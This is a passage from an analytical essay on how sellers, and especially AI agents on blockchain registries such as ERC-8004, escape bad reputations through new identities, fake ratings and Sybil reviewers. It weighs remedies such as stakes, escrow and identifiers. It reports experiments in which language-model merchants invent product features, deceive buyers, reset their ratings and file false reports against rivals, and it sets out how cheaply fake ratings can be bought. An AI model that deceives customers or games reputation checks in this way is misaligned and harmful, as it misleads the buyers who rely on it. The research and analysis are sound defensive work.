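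There are also good reasons to want real names. A buyer who has lost $2,000 may want to sue, and would need to know who the seller is. The issuer could reveal the pseudonym's owner on a judge's order, but only if it kept a way to link the two, which brings back some of the privacy risk. Participation would probably also have to be compulsory, since Kamei's players often hid their permanent numbers when hiding was free.

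Lasting pseudonyms don't stop banned sellers from borrowing identities either, because someone who never plans to sell online gives up little by lending out their only seller name. The system would also have to replace lost credentials, and a banned seller could try to get a second name by claiming to have lost the first. If the issuer makes replacement too difficult, honest sellers who lose the phone that holds their credentials may be unable to stay in business.

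A wrongful ban does more harm the more permanent a seller's name is, so sellers would need to be told why they were banned and have a real chance to appeal. They might also need a way to recover from misconduct they did commit, for the reason Vial and Zurita give. A platform could let old ratings expire, as eBay does by counting only the last 12 months in its feedback percentage. Sellers would then have to trade under a bad record until it expired, instead of dropping it right away by opening a new account.

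## What AI agent registries show so far

AI agents already have a public system of identities and ratings, with almost none of the checks that Amazon applies to its sellers. Under ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, anyone can register any number of agents, and almost anyone can rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most registered identities offered no service and that most of the feedback showed signs of coordination. The paper did not study whether agents with bad ratings leave and return under new identities.

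### How an agent gets a record

A blockchain is a public ledger maintained by many computers, and anyone can add to it for a small fee. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed using one to help agents from different organizations find and assess each other. Its first draft described three registries, for identities, feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. The registry for independent checks had not launched on any of the blockchains Xiong and colleagues studied.

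Suppose Mara, the invented lens seller, launches an agent that values used lenses for a fee. She sends a transaction to the identity registry, which issues a token with the next free number and assigns it to her digital wallet. The token can point to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other programs can reach it, but the file is optional. Nobody asks who she is or checks that the agent exists. *Tempting the Agent* calls this a protocol identity rather than an economic one, because nothing ties the token to the person or firm behind it.

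To rate the agent, a customer sends the feedback registry a number and, optionally, labels such as "quality". Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent. The registry blocks ratings only from the wallets of the agent's owner and anyone the owner has authorized to run it, so Mara can praise her own agent from a second wallet. She can't delete a bad rating, but the reviewer can revoke it.

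Drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* were stricter than the version that launched. A later draft required an agent to sign an authorization before a customer could leave feedback. According to that draft, fake reviewers could still inflate ratings. The rule, which isn't in the launched version, might also have let agents block ratings from unhappy customers.

Tokens can also change hands. Since ratings belong to the token, Mara could sell a good record to someone else, or buy one.

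### Most identities offer no service

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and feedback event on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from launch until May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Identities that point to no file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
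| Identities with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The abstract calls the services in the third row live, but the count covers services declared in the files, whether or not they work. Some agents with faulty files may still work. Even so, the number of registrations is a poor guide to the number of agents doing business.

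On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 identities, nearly half the total. The largest transaction created 182. On BNB Smart Chain, owners registered almost all their agents one at a time. But about 49,000 agents, nearly all of them on that chain, share the same description of a trading agent.

Mass registration can have an innocent explanation. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Identities that start in one wallet may therefore end up with many controllers. It is also possible for a single controller to spread identities over several wallets.

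*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. That figure covers blockchain-based agent markets generally, so comparing it with the May count would overstate growth.

The cost of registering an identity is less certain than the cost of a rating. Xiong and colleagues collected the fees for both but report only those for ratings. Registering is also a single transaction on the same blockchain, so a reasonable guess is that it costs cents or less. The cost is probably higher for agents that store their whole file on the blockchain, as most on BNB Smart Chain do.

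### One rating can change a score

ERC-8004 has no official score for agents. Users choose which reviewers and labels to include, and the registry returns the average. Rated agents have about two ratings each on Ethereum, seven on BNB Smart Chain and four on Base, so one new rating can change an agent's average a lot.

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and someone wants to raise the average to *T* by adding ratings of 100. The number needed is

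*n* × (*T* − *m*) / (100 − *T*), rounded up.

If an agent has four ratings averaging 88, one more rating of 100 raises its average to 90.4. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each of the three blockchains could reach 90 with a single rating, costing 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

Ruining a reputation costs the same. A single zero would pull the agent in the example down to about 70. The registry also accepts numbers far outside the range from 0 to 100. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Anyone who ignores out-of-range ratings is safe from this second attack.

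Few agents seem to have earned enough to make an attack worthwhile. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median total received was 70 cents and the mean was $16.74. The researchers stress that 70 cents is 259 times the cost of a false rating, but an agent that has earned so little also has little to lose from a bad record. These figures are rough because the researchers had to leave out payments through shared wallets and escrow services. Counting those payments could raise an agent's total, but it would also add agents to the calculation, so the median could move either way.

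### Tracing reviewers by who funded them

At least 98.7 percent of the ratings on each blockchain had neither a declared payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether those on Base had paid anyone during the study period by the method agents usually accept. They found that 93.8 percent had not.

A new wallet needs some currency before it can pay fees, so the researchers looked for Sybil identities by tracing where each reviewer's wallet first got its money. They flagged reviewers whose funds led back to the same ordinary wallet, even indirectly. If wallet A first funded reviewer B, and B first funded reviewer C, the method flags both B and C. It also links reviewers on different blockchains.

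Some of the groups look very much like the work of a single controller. One wallet on BNB Smart Chain funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the feedback there. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the wallets then became inactive. The operator sent the money through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The flagging method does not count contracts as funders, so it would miss groups like this one unless something else linked the wallets.

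The method can also wrongly link strangers. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may send it from one wallet to thousands of customers. Xiong and colleagues don't mention excluding such wallets, so two honest reviewers who used the same exchange might count as one campaign. A platform that gives new users a little currency would cause the same problem.

Another reason for caution is that, on Base, the method flagged 92.6 percent of the ratings that cited a payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared payment means little, because nobody verifies it. Yet they matched 669 of these ratings to actual payments, nearly all made through one escrow service. Either some controllers were paying their own agents to make the ratings look real, or the method flagged genuine customers whose money came from a common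 source.

Flagged reviewers did not always favor the agents they rated. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some flagged ratings may come from automated services that test every agent they can find, and these services might use several wallets without meaning to deceive anyone. Zhang and colleagues call the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns, which seems suitably cautious.

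Few of the ratings can be tied to a sale, so they are poor evidence of how well agents serve their customers, even if many of the flags are wrong. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis, found that agents rarely rate each other and that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets.

### What would show an identity reset

Cheap identities make it easy to start over under a new account, but they aren't evidence that anyone is doing so. An agent with a bad rating can often repair its average for less than a cent by adding fake good ratings, whereas the eBay sellers who traded feedback paid 29 cents per rating. Adding fake ratings may be easier than starting over, at least while customers rely on simple averages.

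An agent can also get a clean record while keeping its old one by registering on another blockchain. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found no correlation between the two scores. A customer who checks only one blockchain may miss complaints on the other.

To measure resets, a researcher could start with agents that had several paying customers and then received bad ratings from them. The researcher would then check which of these agents stopped earning or went offline, and whether a new identity appeared with the same payment wallet, service address or source of funds. The study would also need a comparison group of similar agents without bad ratings, since developers abandon and relaunch projects for many other reasons.

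Xiong and colleagues have much of the necessary data, including each token's owners and changes of payment wallet. But they downloaded the agents' files only once, at the end, so they can't tell when a service went offline. They also often couldn't tell which agent a payment was for. Matching agents by description would produce many false links, because 49,000 of them share the same description.

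The public record of who funded each wallet makes it easier for outsiders to link identities than on eBay, where they can't see sellers' bank details. A controller can still hide by funding the new wallet from an unrelated source, so a count of linked identities would be a minimum, as it was for darknet vendors.

### Do ratings make language-model sellers more honest?

A rating deters an agent only if the agent, or the person running it, responds to the prospect of a bad rating. The experiments so far suggest that language models often don't respond unless something prompts them to. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets where experts know better than their customers what the customers need. Reputation had ambiguous effects on the experts' honesty, and its benefits were less stable than in a comparable experiment with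 people.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested language models as merchants that write their own product listings. Each merchant saw some of a product's true features and could invent others to attract buyers. Invented features led to complaints, which lowered the merchant's star rating and later sales. In a comparison group, the rating stayed high whatever the merchant wrote.

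The threat of a lower rating barely changed how much the AI merchants made up. They became more honest only when a fall in their rating was followed by a note telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what they had been doing. When the note stayed in their memory, the share of added features that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without that memory, the merchants went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered.

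Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since the note never mentions honesty. But they also report that showing the note in every round made merchants honest even when they lost nothing by lying. So the note's wording may explain much of the effect.

Ratings still protected buyers, because merchants with low ratings sold less, much as bad sellers on eBay lost market share after 2008. The merchants in this experiment had no way to reset their records. A merchant that could would get its sales back, and buyers would lose that protection.

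*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They traded for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the simulation five times. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item described honestly and $6 on a low-quality item passed off as high-quality. Buyers then gave the seller a thumbs up or down. From a certain round onward, a seller could clear its ratings and start again.

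Sellers did this in an average of 10.6 out of 100 decisions per market. In a separate hypothetical question, they chose a reset 63 percent of the time. The question stated that fraud had earned them many bad reviews, that new buyers would be extremely hard to attract, and that a reset would clear the reviews. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the model can recognize an obvious advantage than that it would reset that often unprompted.

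In the simulated market, a reset had no financial benefit. Buyers had more than enough money to buy all the goods, so every item sold regardless of its seller's ratings. Sellers could take only one action per round, so a seller who reset apparently also lost a round of sales. Sellers had been told that a higher rating "may attract more buyers", and some seem to have acted on that without noticing that it wasn't true.

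Lei and colleagues found that sellers cheated much less when they could back a claim with a deposit that they would lose if the claim proved false. But every market they ran had both ratings and the reset option, so the results can't show whether ratings restrained the sellers or whether resets made them less honest. Wibral's design, which compares markets with and without erasable ratings, would show the effect of resets on honesty if ratings affected sales. Newer models than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would also be worth testing, because more capable sellers might be better at noticing when ratings don't matter, and at profiting from resets when they do.

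## What the seller figures imply for AI agents

An eBay seller who abandons a bad record spends little on a new account but loses more by selling at a discount until buyers trust the new name. In the earlier illustration with $100 items, those discounts came to about $200. The controller of an AI agent, meaning the person or firm that runs it and receives its earnings, may be able to avoid nearly all of this cost. If so, something other than ratings has to keep the agent honest, such as a deposit it can lose or an identity its controller can't replace.

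### What is left of the newcomer penalty

The $200 figure is based on a new account selling 25 items at 8.1 percent below the established price. A controller can avoid the discount by faking ratings for the new agent. At the median fees that Xiong and colleagues measured, 25 fake ratings cost about $1.40 on Ethereum and 7 cents on Base. If customers look only at the average and the number of ratings, the new agent seems established from its first day and needs no discount.

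Customers who ignore ratings without proof of a sale would be harder to fool, because the controller would have to earn each record. But the controller could earn several at once. Mara, the invented lens seller, could run ten copies of an agent under ten names and use up their records one at a time. She would still need 25 discounted sales to build each record, but she would not have to wait for the next one. If her ten agents had a large share of a small market, some customers who left one would end up hiring another.

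The length of the penalty matters even more for agents than for people. An agent that answers 1,000 queries a day makes 25 sales in under 40 minutes. At 10 cents a query, an 8.1 percent discount on those sales would cost it 20 cents in total. If customers instead wanted to see three months of history, about as long as the discount lasted for vendors who moved from Evolution to Agora, the same agent would give up 8.1 percent on 90,000 queries, or roughly $730. Customers could therefore restore much of the penalty by counting months of paid work. An identity's age alone is a poor substitute, because a controller can register a hundred identities today and leave them idle until needed.

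Wibral's laboratory experiment, in which most sellers with a negative record erased it, may be a better guide to how agents will behave than the eBay data. Like his sellers, agents can return immediately and usually have few ratings to lose. An agent's controller could write a script that registers a new identity whenever the agent's average rating falls below a set level. Agents could therefore reset their records much more often than eBay sellers do, though nobody has measured this.

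### Why a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

*Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, models when a reputation keeps such an agent honest. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's record. The reputation level, F, measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports them. Together, F and M determine the volume, v, the value of the business customers entrust to the agent in each period.

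In the paper's numerical examples, the share of the largest possible volume that an agent handles is the square root of the product of its reputation level and its maturity. If the largest possible volume is 100, an agent with a reputation level of 0.9 handles 90 when its maturity is also 0.9, but only 30 when its maturity is 0.1.

In each period the agent either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee, a share f of the volume, minus the cost of doing the work well. An agent that cheats takes a larger share, θ, and then pays κR to get back into business with a poor or empty record. The market can also require a stake, a deposit equal to a share s of the volume, which the agent forfeits after proven misconduct. An honest agent gets the stake back but can't use the money in the meantime, which costs it a share a of the stake each period.

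A better record brings an agent more future fees, which it would lose by cheating. But it also leads customers to entrust the agent with more money now, so the agent could steal more.

Looking at one period only, and leaving out the cost of effort, cheating and honesty pay equally well when

(θ − s) × v − κR = f × v − a × s × v.

Solving for the stake gives

s = [θ − f − κR/v] / (1 − a).

Suppose Mara's agent buys lenses for customers and holds $100 of their money each month (v = 100). It charges a 10 percent fee (f = 0.1) and could steal 60 percent of the money (θ = 0.6). Starting again costs $1 (κR = 1), and money held as a stake could have earned 2 percent a month (a = 0.02). The required stake is (0.6 − 0.1 − 0.01) / 0.98 = 0.5 of v, or $50. With that stake, Mara ends up with $9 whether she cheats or stays honest. Cheating brings in $60, minus the $50 stake and the $1 to start again,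 while staying honest brings in $10 in fees, minus the $1 the stake could have earned.

The price of a new identity hardly affects this result. If starting again were free, the required stake would rise from 50 to 51 percent. But for a very small agent, with a volume of $2, the $1 restart cost alone would remove the gain from cheating.

eBay's newcomer discount would also do little here. An agent's price is its fee, so 8 percent off Mara's $10 fee costs her 80 cents a month. Without a stake, cheating earns her $49 more than a month of honest work, so the discount would have to last about five years to deter her. Customers would protect themselves better by trusting a new agent with less money.

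### When future earnings count

The formula leaves out future earnings. An agent that expects to stay in business loses later fees by cheating, so a smaller stake may be enough to deter it. Gatta and colleagues include these earnings by weighting each period's income by a factor β relative to the period before. If β is 0.9, a steady income is worth ten times one period's earnings.

They find an exact solution for records that barely change from one period to the next. In their standard example, the fee is 6 percent and a cheat takes 70 percent. With the largest volume set at 100, a restart costs 5 and a new identity attracts a volume of 1. The following figures use their solution with β = 0.9 and no stake.

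| Current volume | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.0 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 65.5 |

This agent stays honest while it is small and starts to cheat once its volume passes about 45. Each extra dollar of volume is worth 60 cents in present and future fees if the agent is honest and 70 cents if it cheats, so cheating becomes more attractive as the agent grows. For a more patient agent, with a β of 0.95, the fees on that dollar are worth $1.20, so a better reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest.

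With β at 0.9 and a at 3 percent, the exact solution shows that a stake of about 8 percent of volume would keep even the largest agent honest, while the one-period formula gives 61 percent. The exact solution gives a lower figure because it assumes that records effectively never change, so an agent that starts over stays at a volume of 1 forever. If fake ratings restored the agent's full volume at once, its future earnings would be the same whether it cheated or not, and the one-period formula would give the right stake. The required stake therefore rises toward 61 percent as records become easier to fake.

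Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically for records that change faster. Cheating was advantageous over a smaller range of records when stakes were higher or agents cared more about the future. Their exact solution was close to the numerical one when each update moved a record 0.1 percent of the way toward the latest result, but the two diverged as that figure reached 10 or 20 percent. Many agents' records change at these faster rates, since a fifth rating moves an average 20 percent of the way toward that rating.

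In the numerical results, making cheats start over generally deterred them better than letting them keep their damaged record. But this depends on treating newcomers very harshly, by starting them at 1 percent of the largest volume. If customers treated new agents as mildly as eBay's buyers treated the new postcard accounts, a cheat could escape most of the punishment by taking a new identity.

### The controller and the model may respond differently

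Gatta and colleagues treat the agent as a single decision-maker, but in practice the controller receives the earnings, while a language model may make most of the decisions. Lost sales might lead Mara to rewrite her agent's instructions even if the model never considers its rating.

Instructions can greatly affect whether an AI agent cheats. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, experts run by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 tried to defraud customers by default, but almost never did when instructed to value fairness or total welfare. This is a reason to aim incentives at whoever writes the instructions.

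But a controller can't rely on instructions alone to keep an agent honest. Yang and colleagues found that language-model merchants told to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 percent under pressure to win customers. A controller who never planned any fraud may therefore end up with a bad record and start over.

The same researchers tried explaining to the merchants in every round that invented features would lower their rating and then their sales. The merchants often talked about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false. The note that followed an actual fall in their rating cut the false share to between 6 and 31 percent. A human seller who understood the rule would presumably stop inventing features without having to lose sales first.

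Lei and colleagues found a different inconsistency. When they asked GPT-4o sellers to imagine that the market was about to close, all of them chose to sell low-quality goods. In actual trading without stakes, only about 13 percent of sales were deceptive, although deception was the most profitable choice in every round. GPT-4o's choices depended heavily on how the researchers asked, so neither figure is strong evidence of what it would do in a real market. More capable models might follow the theory more closely, which would make them more responsive to ratings but also more likely to reset when that is profitable.

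Agents are also easier to hold accountable than people in some ways. A platform can log an agent's instructions and everything it does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes unique identifiers that would link an action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compares such identifiers to those for aircraft, which can be used to find information about a single Boeing 747 or about all of them.

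A customer could judge a new agent that has no ratings by the record of an older agent that runs the same model with the same instructions, because the two probably have similar faults. That record would protect the customer more against careless work than against theft, since a dishonest controller can use a very reliable model.

### What each remedy changes

The break-even condition compares the gain from cheating (G) with the values of a good record (*Good*), a damaged one (*Bad*) and a new one (*New*). The main proposals for agents change different terms in this condition.

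| Remedy | What it changes | How a controller might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Reduces G, because the cheat forfeits a deposit | Steal more than the stake, or deceive whoever judges complaints |
| Payment held until the work is done | Reduces G, because there is less money to take | Deliver work whose faults appear later |
| Limit on what a new agent can handle | Reduces *New*, and reduces G for newcomers | Run many new agents at once |
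| Identifier tied to the controller | Brings *New* down to about *Bad* | Use someone else's identity |
| Proof of completed work | Reduces *New*, because a good record is harder to fake | Hire one's own agent, or collude with the checker |

### Stakes and who decides when to take them

A stake can deter a controller who has a hundred spare identities, or one who never intends to return. The best test so far is the simulated market of Lei and colleagues, where sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality. Losing the stake turned the $6 profit on a falsely described item into a $2 loss. Buyers paid $1 to challenge a claim. By the paper's calculation, honesty was more profitable for items with a stake if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims.

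Deceptive sales fell from about 46 per market to 14 when sellers could offer a stake. But the financial incentive can't fully explain the drop, because the stake was optional and every item sold anyway. A dishonest seller could have offered no stake and kept the $6.

In markets without stakes, deceptive sales were also below 10 when the researchers posted a message in the sellers' chat about higher fees, a price war or debt. Stakes made no clear difference when the message was about a price war, although prices were fixed and there was no real price war. The sellers seem to have responded to what they read at least as much as to what they could earn.

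Stakes also have drawbacks. Mara would have to lock up $50 for every $100 she handles, which an honest beginner may not have. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a larger stake never increases honest agents' effort and can reduce it, because the extra business they would win is less profitable. They recommend setting the stake no higher than necessary to prevent theft.

Holding back the agent's payment reduces the need for a stake. ERC-8183, a standard proposed for Ethereum in February 2026, lets a customer deposit the payment while an evaluator decides whether the agent has earned it. If Mara could keep only 11 percent of the money without delivering, instead of 60, the formula would require no stake. But holding back payment doesn't work well if her agent needs the customers' money to buy the lenses.

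Both arrangements need someone to judge what counts as misconduct, and agents may try to mislead that judge. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let competing agents report each other for breaking rules in three simulated settings. Half the agents were bad actors, which in some runs were models the researchers had trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice. In two of the settings, social media marketing and chatbot services, these models filed false reports against competitors. When a single report was enough to remove an agent, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones.

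Ye and Steinhardt's best system kept a reliability score for each agent and imposed growing penalties for repeated false reports. It removed good agents half as often as the simple rule did, while catching the same share of bad ones. But an agent that can replace its identity can also drop its history of false reports, just as a seller can drop a bad rating by opening a new account.

Some complaints are honest mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, honest merchants lost 9 percent of their sales under a flat penalty for complaints, but none when the penalty applied only above the usual rate of mistaken complaints. However, a careful cheat can keep complaints just below that rate.

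### Limits that extra identities can't raise

A market could let each new agent hold no more than $20 of its customers' money. That would work if a controller could have only one new agent, but a controller with 500 new agents could hold $10,000.

AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much honest agents can lose in total to a group of dishonest ones. Each agent sets how much money it trusts others with, and a payment can go through only along a chain of agents with enough trust left. Suppose two honest agents each trust Mara's agent with $10. Together they can lose at most $20, even if she creates a thousand more agents that all trust one another with large sums. Each payment reserves some of the available trust until the customer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases it, and bad feedback removes it permanently.

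In the researchers' tests, losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. The system still depends on a first set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and new providers pay a fee for their first connection to one of them. Mara could also earn people's trust through good work and then steal everything they trust her with, though the limit would cap the loss. Approving a typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $50 job but not for a 10-cent query.

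### Identifiers tied to a controller

If a marketplace could detect that two agents had the same controller, it could attach the first agent's record to the second. The controller would then gain little by replacing an agent that had a bad record with a new one.

Some identifiers don't make this link. Chan's proposal attaches an ID to an instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People can use that ID to find which session caused a problem, but if every session has a new ID, the controller can leave a bad record behind by starting another session. To prevent this, the ID has to be traceable to whoever receives the earnings.

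*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that businesses could refuse to deal with agents that have no ID. This would be easier for services that expect only agents than for those that also deal with people. The paper also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. Borrowed identities are another risk, since brokers already sell verified Amazon seller accounts.

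Customers need to know more than who controls an agent to judge its work. If Mara switches her agent to a cheaper model, its old ratings become a poor guide to how well it will perform. Ideally, customers would see one record for Mara's conduct and another for each version of the agent. Because Mara's own record would carry over, she couldn't present an agent with new software as a newcomer.

According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025), identity systems for agents were at an early stage, and it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale.

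### Proof of completed work

Requiring a payment behind every rating makes a record harder to fake, but perhaps not by much. If a market charges 2 percent on each payment, Mara could hire her own agent for 250 jobs at $1 each and pay only $5 in fees, because the rest of the money comes back to her. Offering 250 real customers an 8.1 percent discount on $1 jobs would cost her about $20.

An independent check of the work would make this harder. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose recording the type of task, the result and how thorough the check was. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs but only ten security audits, all checked by automated scanners. A customer who needs an audit should prefer another agent with fewer jobs in total but 30 audits checked by experts.

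Separate records would also make it harder to build a reputation on easy jobs and exploit it on expensive ones. The eBay seller who built up a score with one-cent offers would have started with no record for selling land.

Chishti and colleagues haven't tested their design. They acknowledge that agents and checkers could collude, and they suggest assigning checkers at random. For newcomers, they mention higher stakes or restricted practice tasks but leave the right balance open.

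### Could careful customers solve the problem themselves?

One objection is that customers will increasingly use agents too. A buyer's agent could read every rating and trace where each reviewer's money came from, which few eBay buyers would bother to do. Newcomers might then face a larger penalty than they do on eBay.

The models tested so far have not been careful buyers. Erlei and Meub's GPT-5.1 customers chose mainly on low prices and overlooked what the prices implied about an expert's incentive to cheat. A cheat returning under a new name could therefore attract them with a discount. In Yang and colleagues' tests, language-model buyers chose a listing with invented features over an honest one at least 80 percent of the time.

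A fixed rule might work better than the agent's own judgment. A customer could program an agent never to entrust more than $5 to a provider with less than three months of independently checked work. The agent would apply the rule every time, whereas the buyers in Wibral's study kept trusting newcomers even though they lost money on them overall. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, honest newcomers would suffer for the misconduct of others, because they would have to start with jobs worth $5 or less.

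Another objection is that many agents will belong to well-known companies. A large bank can't escape its reputation by registering its agent under a new number, because customers will still recognize the bank. The company's name therefore already provides most of the benefit of an identifier tied to the agent's controller. The problem of agents returning under new identities is greatest for those from small or unknown developers, who have the most to gain from a market where anyone can register. If customers respond by hiring only agents from companies they know, they will avoid many cheats, but honest newcomers will find it harder to get their first job.
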